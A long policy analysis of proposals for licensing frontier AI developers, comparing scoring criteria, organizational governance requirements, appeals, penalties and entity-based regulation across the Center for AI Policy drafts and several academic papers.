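Neither the factors Mowshowitz describes nor the six key provisions in the Center for AI Policy's release include the words "management", "governance", "board" or "culture". Both are summaries, so the draft could contain a clause on, say, board oversight that neither mentions. A prominent clause seems unlikely, because Mowshowitz was looking out for discretion over applicants and objected to a single word, "reputation", but he could more easily have missed a minor reference.

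The agency could partly fill the gap by specifying in its scoring rules that a company shows willingness if it has a safety officer whom sales managers cannot overrule. It could also require such an officer as a precaution, because the list of precautions in 8(e) ends with a catch-all category. But the draft would not oblige the agency to adopt either rule, and a later administrator could remove them.

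Section 17 protects whistleblowers "reporting concerns or violations", according to the Center's release. The word "concerns" matters because the engineer with the power-grid result has not necessarily seen anyone break the law. The 2023 framework had no such protection. In the Center's draft it is a general legal rule and, as far as either description shows, does not earn an applicant points. It could still improve the scoring, since an employee who is safe from dismissal can tell the agency that the company does not follow the plan it filed. A legal remedy for retaliation does not by itself lead employees to raise problems early, and neither description specifies where staff should report or what compensation they could get.

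### How the weights decide the result

Even with a fixed list of factors, who gets a permit depends on how much each factor counts, whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and what total is enough. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these choices affect the result.

Suppose the agency gives one score for all the plans and another for all the applicant's qualities, and requires a weighted average of at least 70%. Applicant A gets 90% for its plans and 30% for its organization. If organization counts for 20% of the total, A passes with 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. If organization counts for 40%, A fails with 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66%. A fails whenever organization counts for more than one third. Applicant B, a well-run company with mediocre plans, gets 60% for its plans and 90% for its organization.

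| Invented rule | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Organization counts for 20% | 78, passes | 66, fails |
| Organization counts for 40% | 66, fails | 72, passes |
| 20%, with a minimum of 50% on organization | Fails on the minimum | 66, fails |
| 40%, with a minimum of 50% on organization | Fails on the minimum and the total | 72, passes |

So under the same draft, with the same factors, the agency could license only A, only B or neither. A minimum prevents a company from making up for bad management with well-written plans, which it can buy from consultants. But a minimum may still miss the worst problem if it applies to an average. A rich company might get 100% for resources, 80% for abilities, 50% for reputation and 10% for willingness. Its 60% average would clear a 50% minimum even though the judges think it would probably ignore its own plans. To catch this, the agency would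 need a separate minimum for willingness.

The draft leaves all of these choices to the agency, which must review its criteria at least once a year. Mowshowitz dislikes the scoring system for this reason. He doesn't want an official to award a permit because an application met seven criteria out of ten, and he worries that a company could gather very expensive resources without knowing what it needs to qualify. He would turn more of the factors into clear requirements. This seems right for plans, since a developer that has no way to shut down its model should not be able to compensate with good customer records. Willingness is harder to turn into a requirement because it comes in degrees and nobody can verify it in advance.

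Once the agency had chosen its weights, the courts would have limited power to change them. Under section 6, a court could weaken or set aside a rule that makes a scoring criterion stricter only with clear and convincing evidence that weakening or removing the rule would not pose major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A reader commenting on a repost of Mowshowitz's essay, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, called the section "a sort of one-way ratchet", because the agency could make permits harder to get almost without limit but would have to make findings before making them easier to get.

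It is unclear how this protection would apply to organizational criteria. Adding a minimum score for organization is clearly stricter, since it can only disqualify applicants. Raising organization's weight from 20% to 40% is stricter for Applicant A but more lenient for Applicant B, so a court might reasonably refuse to treat it as an increase in strictness. An agency that wanted its organizational criteria to survive a lawsuit would therefore have a reason to prefer minimum scores to weights.

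Congress would also have trouble stopping the agency from reissuing a rejected rule. Existing law lets Congress disapprove an agency's rule and prevents the agency from reissuing one that is substantially the same. Under the draft, a rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a minimum organization score of 50%, the agency could apparently reissue the rule with a minimum of 40% or 60%. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called the draft the most authoritarian technology legislation he had seen in his career, singled out this provision. Mowshowitz, who defends much of the draft against him, agrees that he has a strong point and would delete the provision.

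### Judges, appeals and prison sentences

The agency would select three "AI Judges" at random to decide each application. These would be human officials appointed by the head of the agency, and private technical evaluators would help them. They could grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or request revisions. They would have 60 days, although the draft allows for cases where the agency lacks the capacity to meet this deadline.

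Sixty days is a short time to judge an organization, compared with the three years the British nuclear regulator spent on Hinkley Point C. In two months a panel could read the plans, check the past forecasts and interview perhaps a few dozen people. It would need interviewers who know what to look for, which is a different skill from testing a model. Nothing in Mowshowitz's account requires the panel to interview anyone, and a busy panel would probably rely on documents.

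Selecting judges at random also makes inconsistent scores more likely. A developer that applies for four permits in one year could face twelve different judges, all scoring the same management. One panel might give the company 70% for willingness and the next 40%, even if nothing at the company had changed. Inconsistency is the usual objection to organizational criteria, and the scoring rules would have to be quite detailed to keep the differences small. The agency could reduce the problem by assessing each company once a year and having every panel use the result, but then a panel might miss recent changes.

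An applicant that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards, because the worst error here is approving a dangerous model, yet the company gets several chances to win approval. Criminal defendants get several chances because the worst error in their case is convicting an innocent person. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, reports that a second official at the agency would have legal standing to contest decisions by its head that were not cautious enough, though confidentiality rules could get in this official's way.

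The fixed board could make organizational scores more consistent, since the same people would hear every appeal. But it would see only appealed cases, and companies do not appeal scores that are too generous.

Mowshowitz reports that the draft sets prison terms of 10 to 25 years for serious offences. These include training a model after being refused a permit, knowingly violating a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application, and fraudulently claiming an intention to take safety precautions. The last is the criminal counterpart of the willingness factor. An executive who submitted a plan to halt training but privately intended never to use it would risk prison as well as a low score. Prosecutors would need to prove that intent. An internal email might provide the proof, though an interview before the permit could not.

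Lesser offences carry six months to a year in prison plus fines. They include knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to avoid scrutiny, and using or improving a frontier model without a permit. Mowshowitz points out that a developer who never applies therefore faces a lighter penalty than one who applies, is refused and goes ahead anyway. This weakness matters particularly for organizational criteria, because a badly run company that expected to score poorly would have a reason not to apply.

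He describes no ordinary procedure for withdrawing a permit when a company's management deteriorates. The President could suspend permits during an emergency lasting up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed, but only if there were a national security risk related to AI. A company that dismissed its safety staff the day after receiving its deployment permit might violate a permit condition, if the judges had imposed a relevant one. Otherwise, the agency might have to wait until the company next applied for a permit.

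### The dispute over "reputation"

Mowshowitz reads the word "reputation" as a sign that a company could follow the rules and still be refused a permit because officials were uncomfortable with it or it had annoyed them. He thinks the factor could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit, or to locking out newcomers in general. Officials would presumably give developers with friends in government high marks for reputation.

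Mowshowitz also gives the best argument on the other side. If the government must let anyone who technically qualifies do whatever they want, the rules have to be safe even when companies look for ways around them. An agency that may not consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, or is simply unwise, has to compensate with stricter rules for everyone. Suppose one developer has twice exceeded the computing budget it declared. If the agency may take this into account, it can put an inspector in that company's data centre. Otherwise, it must either put inspectors in every data centre or accept that some companies will cheat. Mowshowitz adds that some gaps couldn't reasonably be closed by rules that don't allow the agency this kind of judgment.

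He does not think the counterpoint settles the matter. He is uncomfortable with the draft's approach and thinks that, as written, it "calls for too much trust" to avoid picking winners and losers. Robins likewise thinks the draft relies heavily on top officials embracing its purpose, but he doubts that anyone could design a framework for such uncertain risks without powers broad enough to abuse. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the whole draft as an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", so a better definition of reputation would not have satisfied him.

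Random panels offer some protection against favouritism, because an official who wants to help a friend cannot choose which three judges hear the case. The protection is limited, since the head of the agency appoints all the judges and writes the scoring rules. A president who wanted to punish a company could appoint an agency head willing to use either power against it.

Defining reputation would probably help more. The British financial regulator also assesses whether a firm is fit to operate, but it publishes what it considers. An AI agency could likewise define reputation as a company's record on keeping its safety commitments, reporting its incidents and telling regulators the truth. An unpopular company could then point to its record, and a court could check whether the judges had considered anything else. This would answer much of the objection about favouritism. It would help newcomers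 less because they have no record as companies, but the agency could consider what their senior managers did in earlier jobs or leave reputation out of their score.

A defined record would also let an agency account for bad faith. The agency needs to know if a developer exceeded its declared budget, but officials' opinion of the founder adds little. The need to judge bad faith therefore justifies considering past conduct, but not using an undefined word that could cover personal dislike.

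### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy had turned to narrower requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) sought agreement on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. The Center explained that the coming election and a shortened congressional calendar made major legislation harder to pass. Whistleblower protection was the only organizational provision in the draft that the Center also promoted separately, and it is useful with or without a permit system.

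On 29 April 2025, the Center published a successor to the draft, the Responsible AI Act, which covers far fewer developers. It exempts those who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who create narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). To receive a deployment permit, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophic outcomes are sufficient. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand additional safeguards before issuing the permit. The act also sets minimum standards for security and customer checks at AI data centres. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), a page published the next day, summarizes the system as "permitting based on independent private audits".

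The 2024 draft would have had a panel of officials score the application with help from private evaluators. In the 2025 version, private auditors do the first assessment and officials review their work. Several later bills also rely on private auditors approved by government. Auditors who visit many developers could learn to recognize a badly run one, but an auditor whose income depends on developers may hesitate to fail them. That risk depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, which the Center's announcement does not specify.

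The announcement, the page of 30 April and a later page on the act, also titled *Model Legislation* (2025), do not mention the applicant's resources, abilities, reputation, willingness or forecasting record. All three are short summaries, so the act may have dropped these factors or kept them in its detailed provisions. The summaries do show that the Center no longer presented a score as the basis of the decision. The 2025 list also omits whistleblower protection, one of the six key provisions announced in 2024, though the full text may still include it.

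One possible reason for dropping the factors is that, with a threshold of $1 billion, almost every applicant would have ample resources, so scoring resources would reveal little. Another is that removing "reputation" would answer critics who expected favouritism. Neither reason justifies dropping willingness, since a company that can spend $1 billion on training has a great deal to lose by halting. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued in the announcement that it is unreasonable to bet the world's future on every frontier developer always being perfectly responsible. His argument could support either judging how responsible each developer is or requiring safeguards that work even when the developer is not responsible. The 2025 summaries emphasize the safeguards.

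The audits might cover a developer's governance as well as its models, depending on what counts as a safeguard. A model's refusal to help with a bioweapon is a safeguard that an auditor can test without meeting the developer's managers. A rule that the head of safety can stop a deployment is also a safeguard, but to certify it an auditor would have to find out whether the head of safety would be willing to use it. The announcement refers to "independent third-party testing and certification", which fits the first kind better. Some researchers have proposed audits that examine a developer's governance directly, and the 2025 summaries neither require nor exclude them.

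The Center admitted that the act was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but considered it close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. It invited congressional offices to use any part of the act, with or without credit. An office that took only the audit requirement would need to decide what the auditors must examine. If it wanted them to judge the company's willingness to carry out its plans, it could take that wording from the 2024 draft.

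## Academic proposals that tie the licence to safety standards

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a licence that a developer would earn by complying with safety standards, nine months before the Center for AI Policy proposed to score applicants. Most of those standards concern the model. The paper's 24 listed authors come from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper discusses options and is not a draft law, so most of its sentences on licensing contain "could" or "may".

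The argument begins with three problems. Dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep looking for ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly. In 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its release, although Meta had meant to share them only with researchers who applied. A badly run company would make all three problems worse, but in this argument they come from the technology, and the proposed standards are based on that view.

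### Three building blocks

Governments would support an ongoing process in which AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives help write safety standards. Developers would try out practices, and the best of these could become standards and eventually legal requirements. According to the proposal, there was little to build on in 2023, and in particular no robust set of methods for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

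Regulators would also need to see what developers are doing. Companies could volunteer information about their models and development processes, or the law could require them to disclose it. Regulators or third parties could audit companies "against established safety and risk-management frameworks", and the law could protect employees who report dangers. This building block involves the closest look inside the company, since auditing risk management requires examining how people there work. But its purpose is to inform the regulator, and the proposal doesn't make a poor audit result a ground for refusing a licence.

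The remaining building block is compliance, for which the paper offers three options. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, which probably won't be enough for frontier models. A supervisory authority could enforce mandatory standards by naming offenders, fining them or, in the worst cases, shutting them out of the market. Or the government could require a licence, so that a licensing authority can stop a developer before it breaks a standard instead of penalizing it afterwards.

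### The four minimum standards

Developers would have to assess each model's risks thoroughly. They would test for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. A capability counts as dangerous only if it significantly adds to what people could do without the model. The proposal calls for such tests to become standardized and objective, "relying as little as possible on an evaluator's judgment or discretion". An assessment of safety culture would fall well short of that standard because it relies largely on judgment.

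Outside experts would also have to examine the model. They would need enough skill, time, money and access, since a shallow audit may be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. Methods could include attacks by expert red teams and third-party audits of the developer's "risk assessment procedures and outputs". The procedures are part of the company's management system, so these audits would cover more than the model itself.

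The results would then determine whether and how the developer may release the model, according to a standard protocol. The authors sketch four levels:

- If the assessment finds no severe risk, no extra restrictions apply.
- If it finds none but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer monitors the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities.
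- If it finds a severe risk that nobody can reliably reduce, the developer does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

After release, the developer would keep watching for new information. It could repeat a lighter version of the assessment at regular intervals, such as every three months, and before any large update. It should also have the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Someone must be entitled to order the withdrawal, so an organization chart could help to show whether a company has that ability, but the proposal does not specify who that person should be.

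### What the licence would depend on

A deployment licence would be "granted and sustained" if the developer demonstrated compliance with a specified set of safety standards. A developer that stopped complying could therefore lose it. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, by contrast, the power to audit a company might end once the company had its licence. The paper compares the deployment licence to drug regulation, under which companies may sell drugs only after proper testing.

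The paper also considers a development licence, because a deployment licence may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release, staff and contractors may already be using it, and some developers may never intend to release their most capable models. A development licence could require adequate security against theft and "risk-reducing organizational practices", such as keeping registers of risks and safety incidents and assessing risks before starting a new training run. This is the paper's most direct link between a licence and how a developer is organized. Both practices are useful, but they are part of the management system and do not determine who may stop a training run.

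A footnote adds that a government could license "either the activity or the entity". The paper does not choose between them, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework leaves the same question open. Later arguments for entity-based regulation rely on a similar distinction.

One of the paper's precedents does involve judging people. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most Americans who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo security risk assessments meant to keep out bad actors, and submit to inspections. The paper cites the programme to show that governments sometimes regulate research and development directly. It does not use the programme to argue for vetting the applicant, though it could have.

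### Every passage about the developer

The main text refers to the developer's own organization in several places, some more strongly worded than others, but none sets an outright requirement for a licence.

| Organizational matter | Place in the proposal | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of risk assessment procedures | A way to meet the minimum standard on outside scrutiny | Suggested |
| Ability to withdraw a model quickly | A prudent practice under the minimum standard on monitoring | Suggested |
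| Registers of risks and incidents; risk assessment before training | Possible conditions of a development licence | Suggested as examples |
| Security against theft | Possible condition of a development licence, and an additional practice | Suggested |
| Internal governance practices, such as an internal audit function | An additional practice for frontier models | Suggested for future standards |
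| Audits of companies against risk-management frameworks | A source of information for regulators | Suggested |
| Whistleblower protection | A source of information for regulators | Suggested |
| Best-practice frameworks for internal risk governance | Voluntary self-regulation | Suggested |
| Barring people from serving as directors or officers | A power of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited as a precedent | Mentioned |
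| Board composition, adequate staffing, safety culture | None | Absent |

The passage on internal governance is the most important of these for judging a company. It recommends that developers adopt practices that "adequately identify and respond to" the unusual risks of frontier AI, and points to enterprise risk management, the methods large companies use to manage risk across the business. An internal audit function is a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works. But the passage comes under "Additional Practices", outside the four minimum standards, and the paper notes that these practices need more precise definition. The executive summary gives three examples of additional standards and omits internal governance.

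Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, certainly knew about the subject, since he argued in a separate paper the same year that frontier developers need an internal audit function. The omission more likely reflects an attempt to set a minimum on which many people could agree.

### What compliance reveals about a company

The minimum standards would require the developer to reassess the risk after the engineer's finding about the power grid, and to change its release plans if necessary. If managers ignored the finding, the company would breach a standard and could lose its licence. Bad governance would therefore count against a developer once it led to a breach.

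The authority might never find out, because the risk assessment in its files would be the earlier, reassuring one. Outside testers might discover the same capability, or the engineer might report it under a whistleblower law. But if the licence depends on standards for models, the authority has no reason of its own to ask how the company treats bad news.

There is still a good case for judging companies indirectly. A developer could organize itself however it liked, as long as its assessments were sound. The authority would not have to decide whether a large committee works better than a small team with a veto. A rejected applicant could also learn which standard it had missed, which is fairer than losing points for its "reputation".

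Two companies can submit equally good assessments for different reasons. One may have careful staff who feel free to object, while the other may have hired an excellent contractor to prepare its application. Both would get the licence, although the first is much more likely to notice the next problem. Repeating the assessment every few months would narrow the difference, because the second company would have to keep bringing the contractor back.

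*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), a shorter article with the same main title, puts more of the burden on the developer. For the riskiest systems, a company might have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. The regulator would probe the evidence and decide what risk is acceptable. In principle, a safety case could include evidence about management, since a commitment to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous depends on the people who must carry it out. But the article's own example of evidence is "a broad range of safety evaluations".

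The article also cites the turmoil on OpenAI's board in late 2023 as a sign that self-regulation has shortcomings, but none of the standards it lists addresses how a board works. They are the four from the earlier paper plus information security. The article also suggests that companies could commit to spending, for example, at least 20% of their budgets on safety. This is a rare organizational criterion that includes a number, but the article presents it as a commitment companies might make, not as a licence condition.

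### The authors' cautions about licensing

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They warned that licensing 2023 systems could impose burdens disproportionate to the risk. They were judging GPT-4-generation models, so their warning does not establish whether 2026 models meet their criteria for licensing.

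Their other cautions apply to organizational criteria to varying degrees. Rules written too early could lock in poor practices, and a committee structure copied from banking could easily remain a requirement after it stops being useful. Regulation could also burden safety research. A regulator with too little expertise could come to depend on the companies it supervises. This risk may be smaller for organizational criteria, because people who know how to inspect a company's management also work in nuclear power, aviation and finance.

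The paper also warns that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences, and that officials could abuse their control over who gets one. Vague organizational criteria would make abuse easier, as the dispute over "reputation" in the Center for AI Policy's draft showed. The paper recommends subsidies for smaller developers, regular updates to the requirements, and checks on the regulator, such as a waiting period before its staff may work for companies they regulated. It also acknowledges that strict rules could drive developers abroad, and proposes applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, to reduce the incentive to move.

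### When to write principles and when to write rules

If a licence depends on safety standards, regulation must settle how precise each standard should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question without taking a position on licensing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, prescribes or prohibits a specific behaviour. A principle, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, sets an aim and leaves people to work out how to comply. Most requirements fall between the two, and a single law can include both.

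Rules are easier to enforce and tell companies where they stand, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and leave room for new safety methods. They also cost more to enforce, because the regulator has to decide case by case, and they leave more room for bias. Schuett and colleagues suggest four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be at most:

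- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the regulator's aim?

Four other factors help to decide whether legislators, regulators or standard-setting bodies should supply the detail: each body's expertise, its incentives, how well a higher body can oversee it, and how often the requirement needs updating.

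They apply these questions to nine safety practices listed by the British government. Duties to report information can be quite specific, since governments know roughly what to ask for and companies may prefer to keep it private. Requirements for testing dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the methods are immature and most of the expertise is inside the companies. Security requirements fall between the two. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers carry them out, and building up expertise in government quickly. The regime should probably become more rule-based over time. American nuclear regulation instead moved towards principles from the 1990s, after detailed rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents.

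The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. Readers who reject these assumptions have more reason to prefer detailed rules.

### Sound risk governance written both ways

Schuett and colleagues include "sound risk governance" among the requirements a law might impose. Their examples are a central risk function, a board risk committee, and internal assurance, meaning the company's checks on its own controls. Risk governance is not one of the nine practices they work through, but applying their questions to it gives a fairly clear answer.

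People understand the basic risk reasonably well, since managers in many industries have overruled safety staff to meet a deadline. It is less clear which structure would prevent this at an AI developer, because some developers are small independent companies and others are divisions of very large ones. That uncertainty favours a broad principle over precise rules. However, a developer that wants to launch has a reason to interpret a word like "sound" generously, which favours rules or close oversight. Legal certainty also matters more under a licence than under fines, because a company that misjudges an unclear requirement may have to stop work. Together, these considerations favour precise rules for a few matters and a principle for the rest.

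The criterion could be a principle: "People with no stake in a release must assess its severe risks and be able to delay it." As a set of rules, it might read as follows.

1. The board has a risk committee of at least three directors, most of them non-executive.
2. A central risk team reports to the committee, and nobody's pay on that team depends on sales or launch dates.
3. Internal auditors check the team's work every year.
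4. If the head of the team objects to a release in writing, the release waits until the committee has voted.

A hypothetical large applicant satisfies all four rules, but its committee approves every release in ten minutes, and the last head of risk who objected lost his job. A hypothetical small applicant has 60 employees, no committee and no internal auditors, but any of its three senior safety researchers can delay a launch, and one did so twice last year despite the founder's protests.

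| | Rules | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Committee membership, reporting lines, pay terms, audit reports | Interviews and records of past objections |
| Large applicant | Passes | Should fail |
| Small applicant | Fails | Should pass |
| Typical mistake | Licensing a structure that does nothing | Inspectors disagree about similar companies |
| What a refused applicant learns | Which rule it broke | Why the inspectors were not convinced |

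The principle gives the better result here, but only if inspectors conduct the interviews. If they read only documents, they would probably pass the large applicant under either version, and the principle would just add uncertainty.

A legislature could combine the two by putting the principle in the statute and letting the regulator turn a few parts of it into rules. The fourth rule is a good candidate, unlike the number of directors, because a pause after a written objection makes sense in a company of any size, although the small applicant would need someone other than a committee to vote. A developer that broke a rule would not get a licence until it complied, while one that followed the rules but fell short of the principle might get a licence with a condition, such as an inspection before its next release. The regulator could then act on an uncertain judgment about a company's culture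 without shutting it down.

### Whether licensing is feasible

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are more sceptical about licensing. Their law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (December 2024), examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. The title refers to the danger that regulation, like an AI system, may fail to do what its designers want.

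Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarizes the objections to licensing in *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), its policy brief on the research. At best, a licensing regime may be infeasible because it needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. At worst, it could make the public less safe by obstructing useful safety research, and it could leave a few rich companies in control of the market. Many of these concerns also apply to the other three approaches, including registration and audits.

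Organizational criteria also require an agency, and the need may even be greater, because the agency would need staff who can inspect companies as well as test models. The time it takes to set up an agency is a strong objection to a legislature's plan to issue licences next year, but a weaker objection to starting at all. About three years have passed since the brief appeared, and an agency founded then might be working by now.

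The lack of clear eligibility criteria is a more difficult problem. A new agency could adapt criteria that nuclear and financial regulators have published, but it would have no precedent for a test for deceptive AI models. Even published criteria can be unclear. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "technically qualified" without defining it.

The lack of standards for evaluating models could be an argument for organizational criteria. If an authority can't yet test models reliably, it has more reason to check that the developer looks hard for problems and acts on them. However, such criteria can't replace product reviews, as the FDA found in its pilot with software developers. They may compensate for some of the uncertainty in model tests, but they don't make it feasible to license a model that nobody knows how to test.

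The objection about smaller companies applies especially to organizational rules, because much of their cost is fixed. If a risk committee, a risk team and internal auditors cost $10 million a year, they would take up 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. A narrow threshold would help. Anderljung and Korinek expected regulation to affect only a handful of companies, since a frontier model would soon need computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A principle would also help, because the small applicant with three vetoes could satisfy it cheaply.

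### Licence proposals from 2025

Researchers have since added detail about when a developer would need permission and how a government could enforce the requirement, but much less about what the applicant's organization would have to show.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual approach to regulating frontier training runs. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. As risks grew, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might require advance approval for particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The evidence would probably cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, information security, and plans for evaluation and testing. Security and testing plans are partly organizational. In the industries the paper uses for comparison,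 regulators must also be satisfied that the risk assessment was thorough, so they could ask who carried it out and whether anyone disagreed. The proposal does not add a separate test of the developer's governance.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes computing equipment that could block a very large training run unless the developer had a cryptographic licence, a digital permission that only the authority can issue. The licence could expire after a set time, and the authority could decline to renew it if the developer had broken a regulation. This suits organizational criteria well, because the paper proposes licences partly as a response to conduct that the equipment can't observe. A chip can measure how much computing a developer uses, for example, but can't detect whether managers punish people who raise concerns. However, a developer need only have passed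 "some type of audit" to get a licence. If that audit covered only the model, the government would have a very powerful means of enforcement but still know little about the company.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private standard-setting bodies rather than developers. Developers could seek certification from these bodies. A certified developer would be protected from liability when other people misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Certification would be based on technical standards for safety and security, so the developer's character matters mainly as a reason to withdraw protection after bad conduct. Certification would be optional, which makes it an incentive rather than a licence to develop AI.

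American law would also limit what a licensing authority could require. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal vulnerability of model licensing. The First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs, but in Mark and Scher's view this does not rule out regulation. The free-speech objection seems weaker against a condition on who can delay a release, because that condition would not directly restrict algorithms or outputs.

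Mark and Scher also point to administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how they may do it. This may be the greater obstacle for organizational criteria. If Congress authorized an agency to license models that meet safety standards, and the agency refused a licence because the developer's board was weak, the developer could argue that Congress never gave the agency that power. To avoid the dispute, Congress would need to mention the developer's governance in the statute, even if it left the details to the agency.

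## Academic proposals that assess the company itself

A law that applied to the company from the start would give an agency firmer legal ground for refusing a licence over a weak board. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for such a law, though not necessarily for a licence. Dean Ball, who also devised the 2025 scheme for optional private certification, co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

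Under an entity-based approach, the law would apply to a company based on a feature such as its spending, and would cover its handling of particular models along with other activities.

### Why the company and not the model

Part of the argument is that thresholds based on computing power become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when given more computing time per question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 uses the same threshold, so it might not cover such a model either.

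Training computation is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing used to generate training data, and any learning that continues after release. Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would avoid these questions, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities.

Some risks relevant to organizational criteria don't come from the properties of any model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur without a proper background check, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such mistakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models: a very capable autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has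 it. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but combining them would be dangerous. Whether anyone could combine them depends on the company's security and its rules for internal use.

Whether to assess the company or the model depends partly on which industry AI resembles. Anderljung and colleagues compared their deployment licence to drug approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, in effect, that a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think widely used AI is more like banking because developers have to keep monitoring their systems for new attacks. This seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is less convincing for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has little control over it after release. For such a model,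 an authority would need to examine the company before the release.

### Who is covered, and for what

The sample wording in the paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current year. The amount is only an illustration. A legislature could count spending on computing alone, or apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained one sufficiently large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A regulator would therefore have few companies to learn about, and startups would be exempt.

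Spending only identifies the companies that are worth examining and does not measure how well they are run. But the reference to planned spending would be useful in a licensing law, because it would let the authority reach a company before its first very large training run.

Once a company was covered, the regulator could look at how it trains, tests, stores and deploys its models, how it protects secrets, how it watches for insider threats, and how it makes decisions. The possible duties range widely:

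- disclosing the riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities that have plausibly emerged
- adopting procedures to identify and manage new kinds of risk
- adopting structures to enforce those procedures, such as a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions
- accepting oversight like that of nuclear power, with site-specific operating licences, continuous inspections, security clearances and formal training for operators

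Ball and Ramakrishnan think some meaningful transparency is warranted. They take no position on other requirements and warn that they may disagree with each other about them. A licence is therefore one of several requirements a legislature could add to their framework.

A company-based rule can be simpler to apply than a model-based one. If developers must report whenever they release a new model, someone must decide whether a modified old model counts as new. A developer could instead report on all its models at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. A licence could work the same way, with an annual review of the company in place of the four permits per model in the Center for AI Policy's draft.

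The drawback of licensing the company is that a refusal might stop all its frontier research, whereas refusing a permit for one model only keeps that product off the market. An authority would probably hesitate to refuse a company licence over a risk officer's lack of independence. It would need milder options, such as a licence with a deadline for fixing the problem.

### The developers behind the frontier

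One objection is that companies could avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer, fairly convincingly, that courts and regulators already deal with this in corporate, labour and banking law, for example by treating companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

A more serious objection is that the law would cover too few companies. Suppose that in a few years a firm with 40 employees and $20 million can train a model that helps people make a biological weapon. The firm would be far below the $1 billion threshold, so nobody would examine its management, however careless it was.

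Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, so regulating them would remain necessary even if it were no longer enough. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. If only a few smaller firms could build dangerous systems, a separate entity-based scheme might cover them. Otherwise, governments might restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

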